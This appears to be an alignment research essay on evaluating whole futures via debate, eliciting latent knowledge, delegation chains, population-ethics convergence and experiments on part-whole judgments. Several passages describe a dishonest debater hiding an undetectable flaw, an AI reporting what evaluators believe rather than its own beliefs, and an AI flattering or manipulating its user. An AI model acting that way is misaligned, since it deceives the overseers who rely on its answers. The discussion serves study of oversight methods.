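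Debate handles this objection better, because each debater gains by raising whatever the other left out. If Alice values AABB at 40, Bob can point out that two ways of life survive there. The judge needn't have thought of variety beforehand and only has to recognise that it matters and roughly how much. That is easier than designing the clerk's slip, but debate won't help if neither debater knows that the judge would care about variety.

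### Judges with almost no context

Some critics also doubt that people who see so little bring human values to the task. Someone with one minute and a note that reads "20, A" is following instructions, and a calculator could do the same job. If everyone in the tree works this way, the values in the final verdict come from whoever wrote the instructions. Showing each person more would help, but it would also make their questions harder and give a manipulative AI more ways to mislead them.

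A defender can reply that most questions in the tree are factual. Finding out which ways of life survive takes no particular values, and the people near the top, who decide what survival is worth, can have as much time as they need. But these people apply their values to summaries, and someone who reads that both ways of life survive may judge differently from someone who has spent a year in the valleys. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) explains that Ought wanted to learn when a group can do complex thinking if each member has minimal context, but the arguments in those experiments were about film reviews.

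### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no solution to these *obfuscated arguments* and thought the problem might limit both debate and amplification.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem using a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. She and her opponent, Bob, both know that she is wrong about at least one range, but neither knows which. Bob has to pick one to challenge, and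 he will almost certainly pick a range that contains no factor.

A secret prison could cause the same problem. Suppose a world has a million districts, and their food shipments feed more people than the districts report, so both debaters know there is one prison somewhere. Alice claims that no district contains it. If Bob can't find the prison, he can only guess which district to send the judge to, and his chance of being right is one in a million.

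An earlier protocol avoids the problem by giving up this kind of splitting. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) wanted to remove the original proposal's unrealistic assumption that an honest debater can simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps. Under their rules, a debater needs only a manageable number of steps, but has to write out the entire argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this human-checkable version can be far too long to produce, even if the version that an AI could check is short. A complete written case for the value of a whole future would presumably be too long as well.

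### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller parts until the judge can check one directly. Alice gains or loses in proportion to Bob's error, depending on whether she got its direction right.

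In the prison example, Alice divides the world into ten regions, and Bob gives each a one in ten chance of containing the prison. She picks one, they divide it into ten again, and after six rounds they reach a single district with a one in a million chance. If Alice says this figure is too high, she is almost certainly right but gains only a millionth of a point. In the rare case where the prison is there, she loses nearly a whole point. On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know where the prison is either.

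An honest Alice who knows the answers can beat a Bob who gives false odds. In each round, she picks the part where his odds are most wrong, and then does the same within that part. Eventually his odds for the parts contradict his odds for the whole, or they reach a part the judge can check directly and the judge finds that his odds are false. The stakes rise in each round, so what she wins at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

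Honest arguments are sure to win only if they have a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Let z be the true answers about the parts, z′ a set of answers that may contain mistakes, and M the rule that combines answers into a verdict. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

whenever P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for each part i, P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε.

If ρ is small, slight doubts about the parts can cause only slight doubt about the whole. Here are the smallest possible values of ρ for four true claims about a world of 999 valleys, if the debaters split each claim into claims about single valleys:

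| True claim | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Both ways of life survive | Mistakes about every A valley, or about every B valley | 2 |
| Most valleys are happy (666 are) | Mistakes about a quarter of the happy valleys | about 4 |
| Most valleys are happy (500 are) | A mistake about one happy valley | 500 |
| No valley contains a prison | A mistake about one valley | 999 |

The claim that variety survives concerns the whole world, yet it is the most stable claim in the table. Additivity is therefore a poor guide to what debaters can establish. The hardest claim to establish is that nothing terrible is happening anywhere. An honest Alice could still win with a different argument, such as one based on several independent inspections, each thorough enough to settle the matter. Without a stable argument, she may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this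 risk for the sake of safety, because their guarantee against false claims holds even when the arguments are unstable.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular question wrong. The proof shows only that a good strategy exists for Bob. Its procedure for constructing that strategy needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. The proof's bound on Bob's work also grows very fast with the number of parts in each split, and ten parts contribute a factor of more than ten billion. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition.

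A follow-up, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), removed some of these limits. It lets Bob either show that Alice's split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one part to pursue. Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 research papers are correct and support it, and Alice claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she claims that exactly 50 papers qualify, only one of those claims may be false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects to the split instead.

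If each claim about a paper keeps splitting in the same way through five levels, Bob has at least a one in 1,024 chance of following a lie to the bottom. Repeating the debate a few thousand times will almost certainly expose the lie, while a full check would take 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, judgments. Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, not only on average, whatever the other debater does.

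Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it only queries human judgments and assumes no pattern in them. The number of queries needed to find a flaw with reasonable probability grows at least as fast as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels and ρ is the value for the best available split. If the best split for the prison divides each part of the world into ten at each of six levels, then ρ is 10 and ρ^d is a million, the number of districts.

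Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that a computer can check every line of precise claims, such as mathematical proofs, and that looser claims will have enough independent evidence for a stable debate. The claim that nobody in a world is enslaved may have neither advantage, because one overlooked slave would make it false, and a computer can't check it without a human judgment about what counts as slavery.

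## Judging only what is near and delegating the rest

Amplification and debate both still require someone to judge how good a whole world is. In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues suggest leaving this judgment to wiser successors. People today would only have to judge what happens to them over the next day and choose whom to trust with the next judgment, while AI systems keep them safe.

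### Questions with clear answers

This plan relies on what Christiano and colleagues call *narrow* elicitation. The AI has to answer honestly only questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. "Did Ann eat today?" meets both conditions, but the question of whether an alien form of life matters morally does not.

On this view, borderline cases do little harm. Ann is plainly alive and healthy if the world is going well, so if it has become hard to say whether she is alive, something has already gone wrong, and people can reject that future without needing a precise answer.

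The most important questions are about causes. Suppose a camera shows Ann eating breakfast. The usual explanation is that Ann is safe and the camera works. But the camera could be showing a film of her or an actor, or tiny computers could be controlling some of her neurons. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way. The AI has to tell people whether the usual explanation is true. If it isn't, the AI doesn't have to explain what really happened, which may involve technology that nobody understands yet.

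The same test works for identity. If somebody swaps Ann's chair for an exact copy at 7:05, the chair still looks the same at 7:06, but the explanation that nothing has happened to it is false. That explanation is also false if they replace the chair one splinter at a time, even though philosophers may disagree about whether it is still the same chair. Christiano and colleagues hope to check people's growth in a similar way, by tracing a wiser person back through ordinary causes to somebody alive today.

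Some influences on people would go unreported. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7, the AI may attribute this to chance even if tiny machines in his brain influenced his choice, because people had no better explanation of the 7. But if the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, the AI can't claim that he is remembering what he learned at school.

Christiano and colleagues left open how to train an AI to answer even these questions honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training which judges only behaviour, and does not favour one AI over another that is equally capable, may produce an AI that says what its evaluators would believe instead of what it believes. This can happen even if the evaluators make no mistakes in training. The theorem does not show that this failure is inevitable,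 and it assumes that the evaluators would err in some situation outside training and that they and the AI describe the world with the same variables.

### From one delegate to the next

Suppose Ann's AI is deciding whether to lock her door tonight. It predicts what she will be like tomorrow if it does and if it doesn't. Ann asks about both versions of herself and learns that one of them missed a meal, so she prefers the other. She has only looked at what happened to each version and decided which one she would rather have make the next judgment, without trying to calculate where locking the door will lead in fifty years.

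In the full procedure, Ann chooses her favourite from all the people she could delegate to, in all the futures that the AI is considering. Call this person H₁. H₁ then chooses H₂ from the same futures, and so on:

Ann → H₁ → H₂ → H₃ → … → H_limit

The AI takes the action today that it predicts H_limit, the delegate reached after many steps, would like best. Ann will usually choose a slightly older version of herself as her delegate, because she trusts people who are very like her. But she can choose somebody else if she is about to die or thinks they would decide more wisely, and she can even choose a machine. The delegates don't exist yet, so the AI has to predict all of their choices.

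Ann's verdict on tomorrow only determines who judges next, and the procedure never adds up the value of her days. H_limit can therefore consider the world as a whole and care about equality, variety or the shape of a life. If H_limit comes to think that a world with both ways of life is better, H_limit can rank AABB above AAAA, even though Ann has never left her valley or thought about variety. Unlike the designer of the clerk's slip, Ann doesn't have to know beforehand what matters, as long as someone further along the chain finds out.

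But the AI may have to act before anyone finds out. Suppose the last followers of B will give up their way of life next year unless somebody helps them. Whether they do makes no difference to Ann's tomorrow, but it may matter a great deal to H_limit. Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict in any detail what such distant people would think. They think it only needs to keep people safe and acquire "flexible influence", meaning resources that people can use for whatever they eventually decide. An AI that wanted power for itself would also have to reason about influence, so an equally capable AI should be able to do so on Ann's behalf.

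That reply works well for values that resources can serve later, but less well for values that depend on history. Money cannot restore an unbroken tradition after its last followers have abandoned it. An unreported genocide abroad is also absent from Ann's day, but it is an easier case because the AI can predict, without solving any philosophical problems, that almost any delegate who learned of it would condemn it.

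### What the plan assumes

Christiano and colleagues explicitly assume that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence. They also assume that people are content for AI systems to provide the basics, judged by present moral views, and otherwise to wait for future people to decide what is good. Finally, they assume that the AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what they will say later, and that the people in the chain are basically reasonable.

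Waiting is harder if there are rivals. An AI that has nobody to protect might take over resources while Ann's AI is still looking after her. Christiano hopes that for any strategy such a rival could use to gain lasting influence, people can use a similar one to gain a similar amount. He calls this *strategy stealing*. Critics see a tension between gaining influence and respecting people's immediate wishes. Ann may not want her AI to gamble with her savings or her town's water supply, but the rival can take such risks without her permission.

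The plan also needs delegates to report when things have gone wrong. A delegate might find that the AI has no way to get them food that night, and wish it had acted differently years earlier. Today's AI should learn from that complaint. But if avoiding the mistake would have led to a future with different people, the delegate has to recommend a past in which they themselves would never have existed. A delegate who is fairly satisfied with life may prefer to report that all is well.

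### Small errors

Each delegate has to judge the next one well, and small errors could accumulate. Suppose every daily choice moves Ann's successors one unit further from good judgment, always in the same direction. After ten years, they are 3,650 units away. But if each successor also corrects 1% of the accumulated error, the distance never exceeds 100 units.

The most important thing about a mistake is therefore whether people can still notice it afterward. A person who misses a meal gets hungry, so they know about the mistake and can plan better. But a person who is coming to enjoy flattery may not notice the problem, because that enjoyment also influences their choice of the next delegate.

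Each judgment is easier because nobody has to compare the two ends of the chain. Ann might be unable to tell whether a woman living in 2060 is wise or corrupted, since either could make the woman seem strange to her, but a delegate in 2059 can judge whether 2060 looks good. This also means that Ann and every delegate could approve of their own choices even though Ann would be horrified by the person at the end. Her horror wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong, because people wiser than Ann should disagree with her about some things.

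Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially inevitable, since people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow. They hope this "bucket brigade" of successive selves will eventually reach good conclusions. People with AI can still change as slowly and cautiously as they would without it. If their future selves can't work out what to do, even with better tools and many generations to think, Christiano and colleagues see little hope of any solution.

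### An advertisement for paperclips

The risk is greater when somebody else wants to steer the chain. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Every day looks fine, but five years later that person decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Narrow elicitation does not reveal the problem, because the advertisement works in a way the viewer can't understand and would regard as chance.

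Christiano and colleagues rely on such manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it. Suppose Ann watches a ten-second advertisement, and any of 1,000 advertisements could have filled the slot. She has no preference between them, because she doesn't know how they would affect her. If she watched any of 999 of them, she would later think that a world full of paperclips would be bad, but if she watched the remaining one, she would think it would be marvellous. The AI can discount the unusual verdict without having to detect the manipulation that caused it.

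This averaging can also discard good influences. If one conversation in 1,000 would have given Ann a sound argument for changing her values, the method treats her change of mind as another oddity. She can prevent this if she knows beforehand what she wants to be influenced by, for example by asking to hear from a friend she trusts. But if she can't tell whether the friend is helping or manipulating her, she can't learn that from the average either. A precise definition of manipulation would help, but *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes a definition that can't be gamed as merely nice to have.

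Averaging over possible situations can mislead an AI when only a few of them are healthy for people. Suppose most slight changes to the air would make people lose their reason, so slowly that no outside observer could tell. An AI that averaged over the possible mixtures would conclude that madness was the proper result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI depart from the average when one situation is closest to the conditions that people are adapted to. They would not let it favour whatever happens by default, since the default may include manipulation by other people.

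The AI also has to work out what a manipulator might have done instead. If two marketers both promote paperclips and the AI imagines only one of them choosing differently, the other may still succeed, and Ann would love paperclips in every version. The AI would have to vary both choices together. Christiano and colleagues say that reasoning about alternatives may remain an open problem even if narrow elicitation works.

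Ann's own AI might manipulate her too, because making her easy to please could be simpler than gaining the influence she will need. The proposed safeguard is to have people rate futures other than the one they live in. If an AI has flattered one future Ann into giving her world 10 out of 10, an Ann from a different future can ask what happened there and give it 3. But this second Ann may have different preferences from everyone in the world she is judging.

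### Comparison with ordinary life

The comparison with ordinary life is fair for people's everyday errors. Anyone who distrusts the chain because Ann might choose badly tomorrow should distrust her life without AI for the same reason. But the procedure changes how new Ann's circumstances may be and how her tomorrows are selected.

AI could put people in situations that nothing in their past has prepared them for. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai points out that machine-learning systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. He worries that even "aligned" AIs could unintentionally corrupt people's values. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a general problem of rapid technological change and recommend moving slowly, which is sensible but conflicts with the need to keep up with rivals.

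A more serious difference is that the AI selects among tomorrows. Christiano and colleagues themselves say that harmful influence is rare unless somebody selects for it, and an AI that searches for the tomorrow Ann will rate highest is selecting. Suppose one possible tomorrow in a million contains a trap, a subtle influence that makes the next Ann look wiser than any other while ruining her judgment. In ordinary life, her chance of falling into a trap on a given day is one in a million, or about 0.4% over ten years. If her AI compares ten million tomorrows each day, about ten of them contain traps, and she will almost certainly rate one of those ten highest.

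Christiano and colleagues mention a partial remedy for cases where the favourite is unusually likely to choose badly: delegating to a probability distribution over people. If Ann's AI picks at random from the 100,000 tomorrows she likes best, the daily chance of a trap falls to about one in 10,000, which still adds up to about 31% over ten years.

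## Whether holistic values still matter in a very large world

The worlds being compared are mostly alike, since they share the same past and the same distant galaxies. On a holistic view, this shared part can change how the worlds rank, which seems to rule out judging them only by the parts that differ. But Tarsney and Thomas prove that if the shared part is large enough, many views on which value is not a sum rank the options almost exactly as a sum would.

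### From an average to a sum

Their opening example has 10 billion people, all at welfare 1. One option raises everybody to 2. Another leaves them at 1 and adds n new people at 1.5. On total utilitarianism, adding people is better once n passes about 6.7 billion. On average utilitarianism, raising everybody is better however large n is, because it brings the average to 2, while adding people at 1.5 keeps the average below 1.5.

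Now suppose the world also contains 10^17 individuals at welfare 0, whatever anyone chooses, and let n be a trillion (10^12):

| Option | Total welfare | Number of individuals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10^10 | 10^17 + 10^10 | 0.0000001 |
| Raise everybody to 2 | 2 × 10^10 | 10^17 + 10^10 | 0.0000002 |
| Add a trillion people at 1.5 | 1.51 × 10^12 | 10^17 + 10^10 + 10^12 | 0.0000151 |

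Adding people is now better even on average utilitarianism, and it raises the average about 150 times as much as the other improvement. Total utilitarianism gives the same ratio, since 1.5 × 10^12 is 150 times 10^10. The number of individuals is nearly the same in every row, so ranking by the average amounts to ranking by the total.

The 10^17 individuals are the *background population*. More exactly, the background contains, for each welfare level, the smallest number of individuals at that level across all the options. Everyone else belongs to the *foreground*. Who the individuals are doesn't matter, so if a choice changes which mice are born next year but not how many live at each welfare level, the mice are still background.

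One view *converges* with another if, whenever the second view ranks one foreground above another, the first view does too once the background is large enough. How large it must be can depend on the foregrounds. In a stronger sense of convergence, the views also come to agree on how much better one option is than another, as they do about the 150.

The first theorem of Tarsney and Thomas shows that average utilitarianism converges in both senses with critical-level utilitarianism, where the critical level is the average welfare of the background. If Z is a background with average welfare c, adding a foreground X changes the average by

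(total welfare of X − c × |X|) / (|X| + |Z|),

where |X| and |Z| are the numbers of individuals. The top line is the value of X on critical-level utilitarianism. If Z is far larger than any foreground, the bottom line is almost the same for every option, so the option with the largest top line wins. In the example c is 0, which makes the critical-level view total utilitarianism.

The theorem also gives the background size at which the ranking must agree. With a trillion new people, a background population of about 3.4 billion at welfare 0 is enough, fewer than the number of people alive today. But agreement about amounts requires a much larger background. With 10 billion in the background, adding the trillion people is only about twice as large an improvement as raising everybody to 2.

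*Variable-value views*, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises towards an upper limit. They resemble total utilitarianism in small populations and average utilitarianism in large ones. They converge with the same critical-level view, but no single population threshold works for all of them, because the function can stay nearly proportional to population size up to any given size.

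Convergence is a problem for people who chose an averaging view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Under average utilitarianism, with the same 10^17 individuals at 0, adding a trillion lives at welfare 0.1 is better than adding 10 billion at welfare 5. If the background average is positive, adding enough lives worth living can be worse than adding lives of misery. Average utilitarianism can have either problem, depending on who else exists, whereas an additive view with a single critical level has only one of them.

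### Equality and rank

Some egalitarians subtract a penalty for inequality from total welfare. One version bases the penalty on the average gap between two people, multiplied by the size of the population and by a constant α below one half. With a large background, each foreground life at welfare w then contributes

f(w) = w − 2α × (average gap between w and the background) + α × (average gap within the background).

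For example, suppose half the background is at welfare level 0 and half at 10, and α is a quarter. Then an extra unit of welfare counts for 1.5 if it goes to someone below 0, 1 if it goes to someone between 0 and 10, and 0.5 if it goes to someone above 10. This is a form of prioritarianism, with weights determined by the background. Whether Ann is better off than Bob hardly matters, because almost all the gaps that involve either of them are gaps with the background. Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version of this result for any smooth measure of inequality that depends only on the proportion of people at each welfare level.

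*Rank-discounted* views order people from worst off to best off and give less weight to those at higher ranks. If the weights level off above zero, the view converges with total utilitarianism as the background grows, provided that nobody in the foreground is worse off than everyone in the background. This happens because a large background moves the foreground to ranks where the weights are nearly equal.

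The exception is geometric rank-discounting, which multiplies the welfare of the kth worst-off person by β^k, for some β between 0 and 1. A large background can put so many ranks between two people that the better-off person's welfare gets almost no weight compared with the other's. With a background of 100 people at welfare 100 and a β of 0.9, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, although the second pair has 900 more units of welfare. As the background grows, the view converges with critical-level leximin, which is separable but not additive. Tarsney and Thomas think that some of its consequences are crazy. For example, adding one excellent life, just below the best in the background, can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it. But because critical-level leximin is separable, a local judge could still apply it.

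### How large the background is

About 10^11 human beings have ever lived, roughly ten times as many as are alive now. The total is far higher if animals are included. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 10^11 × 0.1 × 6.6 × 10^7, or 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10^20.

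A critic could count simple animals for less. If a mouse counts as a fiftieth of a person, the mammals count as about 10^16 people. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas calculate that weighting the mammals by the number of neurons in the cortex, using mice to represent all of them, reduces the total to about 2.3 × 10^14. Weighting by lifespan as well reduces it to about 2.3 × 10^13, which is still more than a thousand times the present human population.

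These numbers look smaller when compared with the number of people who could live in the future. If 10 billion people at a time live for a century each until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, there will be 10^17 future people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that a civilization spread through space could support 10^52 lives. Only other civilizations could make the background population larger than that. The universe appears to be at least a hundred times the size of the part that anyone from Earth could ever reach, so if civilizations are common, at least 99% of them are out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this than about the count of mammals, because nobody knows whether other civilizations exist.

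### Leaving out what nobody can affect

A defender of average utilitarianism could avoid all of this by averaging only over individuals in the *causal future* of a choice, the region its effects could reach. The average would then exclude the ancient Egyptians, the mammals and the aliens, which many people would welcome.

Tarsney and Thomas give three replies. First, it is easy to see why making the world better is a reason to act, but much harder to see why improving one region should count in an act's favour if the act makes the world as a whole worse.

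Second, people who accept the restriction can work against each other even if they share the same values and information. Suppose Ann must create either one person at welfare 0, who lives now, or one at −1, who lives later. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6, who also live later. Bob doesn't count anyone who has died by the time he chooses. If Ann creates the person at 0, he will therefore prefer one person at 6 to three at 5. If she creates the person at −1, he will prefer the three, because they do more to dilute the bad life.

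| Ann creates | Bob creates | Average for Ann | Average for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |

Ann foresees Bob's choices and creates the person at −1, because 3.5 is better than 3, but both would have preferred the last row to this result. Ann and Bob could also be the same person at two different times, so a chain of delegates who each ignored their own past could have the same problem.

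Third, most choices leave a large background population almost unchanged, even within their own causal future. Spending a million dollars on bednets against malaria will barely change how many wild animals live at each welfare level over the next century, and those animals include at least 10^12 mammals.

The third reply works for a charity's budget but not for a choice that reshapes everything within reach. For such a choice, the defender has to answer only the first two replies, and someone who already finds it absurd to consult Egyptologists may think the first is weak.

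Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* raises the same issue for views on which value has an upper limit. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe is full of civilizations, then humanity can change only a tiny part of the total, and value is almost linear across so small a range even if it levels off overall. One could instead apply the limit only to the difference that humanity makes, but such a view can rank one gamble above another that has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of goodness.

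### Choices that shape most of the future

The comparisons that alignment researchers care about may involve almost everyone who will ever live. Tarsney and Thomas examine a case of this kind. The present generation contains 10^10 people at welfare 1. If humanity avoids a catastrophe, which has a 50% chance of happening, 10^17 future people will live at welfare 2. The background average is 0. Their results imply the following figures for how much welfare each present person could give up, without making things worse overall, to cut the risk by one in a billion:

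| View and size of background | Sacrifice per person |
|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism, none | 0.000000002 |
| Average utilitarianism, 10^13 | 0.000004 |
| Average utilitarianism, 10^20 | 0.02 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, any size | 0.02 |

With a background population of 10^13, average utilitarianism gives survival two thousand times more weight than it does with no background population, but still five thousand times less than the additive view does. The future people would outnumber the background population so heavily that average welfare would be close to 2 whether there were 10^17 of them or 10^18. Adding up local judgments would therefore overstate the future people's importance under average utilitarianism.

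Uncertainty about the background raises another difficulty. The theorem about amounts carries over to gambles if a large enough background is certain to exist, and Tarsney and Thomas leave uncertainty about its size to later research. Even a small doubt can matter a lot, because one life moves the average much more in a small world than in a large one. Suppose, in the first example, there is a one in a thousand chance that the 10^17 others don't exist. If they don't, raising everybody to 2 gives an average about 0.5 higher than adding the trillion people does. If they do, adding the trillion gives an average about 0.000015 higher. Someone who maximizes the expected average should therefore raise everybody to 2. Adding people has the higher expected average only if the chance that the others don't exist is below about one in 34,000, and a background of undetected aliens is much less certain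 than that.

### What the judge still has to know

Where the theorems do apply, an evaluator can score lives one at a time, using the same weights for each. But those weights depend on facts about the whole world. On average utilitarianism, the only such fact is the background average, which the evaluator doesn't need if every option contains the same number of individuals. If the numbers differ, the average can determine which option is better. For example, adding a trillion people at 1.5 makes the world better if the background average is 0, but worse if it is 1.6, because each new person then counts for −0.1.

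Nobody knows the average welfare of the background population. If that population consists mostly of small animals that die young, Tarsney and Thomas expect the average to be near zero, perhaps slightly below it. If advanced civilizations dominate, the average could be very high or very low. An egalitarian's weights depend on the whole distribution of welfare, which is even harder to estimate.

Whoever supplies this information also gains some control over the verdict. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy, who can exchange messages but nothing else. By creating enormous numbers of tiny creatures with almost no welfare and sending proof of it, the Andromedans could make the average utilitarians act like total utilitarians. A false report would work just as well if the average utilitarians believed it.

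The theorems also assume that value depends only on how many individuals there are at each welfare level, so they don't cover the value of variety. Suppose a million other valleys exist besides the original four. If both ways of life already flourish among them, the world gets the bonus of 8 whatever the four valleys do, and each of the four adds 10. If all million follow A, the first of the four to follow B adds 18 and the next adds 10, as before. These amounts would be the same with a billion other valleys, unless some of them followed B.

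Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of joint work with Tarsney, develops a theory in which variety has this kind of importance. The theory places every type of experience on a map, with similar types close together. The value of each region rises with the welfare there but levels off. The draft illustrates this with the curve x/(x + 1), where x is the amount of welfare near a point. If the universe already contains 99 units of one kind of joy, another unit adds about 0.0001, while the first unit of an entirely different kind adds 0.5.

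On this view, populations whose experiences don't resemble each other contribute value separately, so the view is additive in many ordinary cases. Distant aliens matter to a choice on Earth only if their experiences are like the ones at stake. Forethought finds this less strange than the usual Egyptian objection suggests, because if trillions of perfect copies of an Egyptian society had already existed, that would seem a good reason to create something new instead. But evaluating a choice then requires knowing which kinds of experience the rest of the universe contains and how much of each, which is far more information than an average. In an infinite universe, every region of the map of possible experiences might already be full, and on the simplest version of the view, nothing people did could then make the world better.

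The theorems also don't cover values that depend on relationships or history. An egalitarian who objects only to inequality between neighbours or trading partners doesn't compare Ann with prehistoric mice, so adding mice to the background doesn't change how much the gap between Ann and Bob matters. Likewise, if an unbroken tradition is valuable in itself, a billion inhabited planets elsewhere don't reduce the loss when its last followers abandon it.

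## Whether people's judgments of parts match their judgments of wholes

Even if the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, adding up people's judgments of the parts only works if they match their judgments of the whole. Someone who judged everything correctly would value a whole at the total of the values they gave its parts. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do this for episodes of pain, human lives and environmental programmes, and found that people often don't.

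A mismatch between people's judgments of the parts and their judgment of the whole doesn't show which is wrong. People may combine the parts badly when they judge the whole, in which case adding up their judgments of the parts would correct the error. They may value something in the whole that can't be seen in any single part. Or they may misjudge the parts because they see each one alone.

### A minute and a half in cold water

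In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for a minute. In the long trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for a minute, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about a degree. Most of them found the extra 30 seconds less painful than the first minute, but still painful. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

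The students reported their discomfort throughout by adjusting a meter that ran from 0 to 14. After a minute, the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, and it fell by 2.65 over the last 30 seconds of the long trial. These reports are local judgments of single moments, and they add up to more discomfort in the long trial. In a second experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 people made the same odd choice, so the meter didn't cause it.

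Bad memory isn't the whole explanation either. In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people judged how bad an episode had been for somebody else, using a list of discomfort ratings that this person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged an episode of 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than one of 2, 5, 8, which is the same episode without its last five minutes. A rule that considers only the worst and last ratings gives the same verdict:

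| Ratings | Sum | Average | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The worst and last ratings explained 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and the length of the episode explained only another 3%. These people saw every rating and still ranked the two episodes in the opposite order from the sums of the ratings.

Kahneman and colleagues consider the students' choice a mistake. No student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after a minute would choose to keep a hand in slowly warming water instead. Most of the students also said, wrongly, that the water in the long trial never got as cold as in the short one. One of them muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense," after comparing the lengths of the trials.

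That student had noticed the conflict, but the experimenters didn't ask anyone to choose again. A further experiment could show people their two discomfort records side by side and repeat the question, or offer them the towel after a minute. If nearly everyone switched to the short trial, that would confirm that choosing the long one had been a mistake. If some people still chose the long trial and said that a gentler ending was worth the extra pain, adding up the moments would misrepresent what they want.

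Doctors face this problem when adding some milder pain to the end of a procedure would improve the patient's memory of it. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) examines this dilemma. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to the extra pain if a doctor described it, but that patients who had been through both versions would generally prefer to repeat the longer one. People usually trust a choice based on experience more than one based on a description, but here the experienced patients' choice seems to come from a faulty evaluation. If each delegate in a chain looks back over a day and reports how it went, the same fault could lead them to approve of the day with more suffering.

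### Ratings of whole lives

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) think that the rule the students broke has the force of a logical principle: extra moments of misery make an experience worse, and extra moments of pleasure make it better. This is very plausible for holding a hand in cold water, but less obvious for a life, where a year may matter for how it fits into the rest of the life as well as for how it feels.

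*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which people broke the rule for lives too. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The paper calls this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable when some moderately bad years were added, which the paper calls the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

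Some of this could come from how people understand the question. Suppose a woman has thirty years worth 10 each, followed by five worth 6 each. The extra years raise her total from 300 to 330 but lower her average from 10 to about 9.4. Someone who takes "How good was her life?" to be about the average should give the longer life a lower rating. That rating wouldn't mean she would have been better off dying at thirty.

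Someone who agrees with Velleman about the shape of a life could also defend the ratings, since the longer life declines toward the end. But participants in all three studies also neglected how long the lives were, which is harder to defend, because a person can care about the shape of a life without thinking that thirty wonderful years are as good as sixty.

Kahneman expected the James Dean effect to disappear once people saw both versions. But he recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that when the same participants rated both lives in immediate succession, the extra years still made the life seem worse. That people keep this judgment when comparing the lives directly is some evidence that they mean it. It would also be useful to ask participants for advice. Suppose the woman is ill at thirty, and an operation would give her the five mildly pleasant years. If people would tell her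 to have the operation but still rate the longer life lower, their ratings probably measure how satisfying the story is, and a judge choosing between futures shouldn't rely on them. If they would tell her to refuse, they do think the extra years make her life worse.

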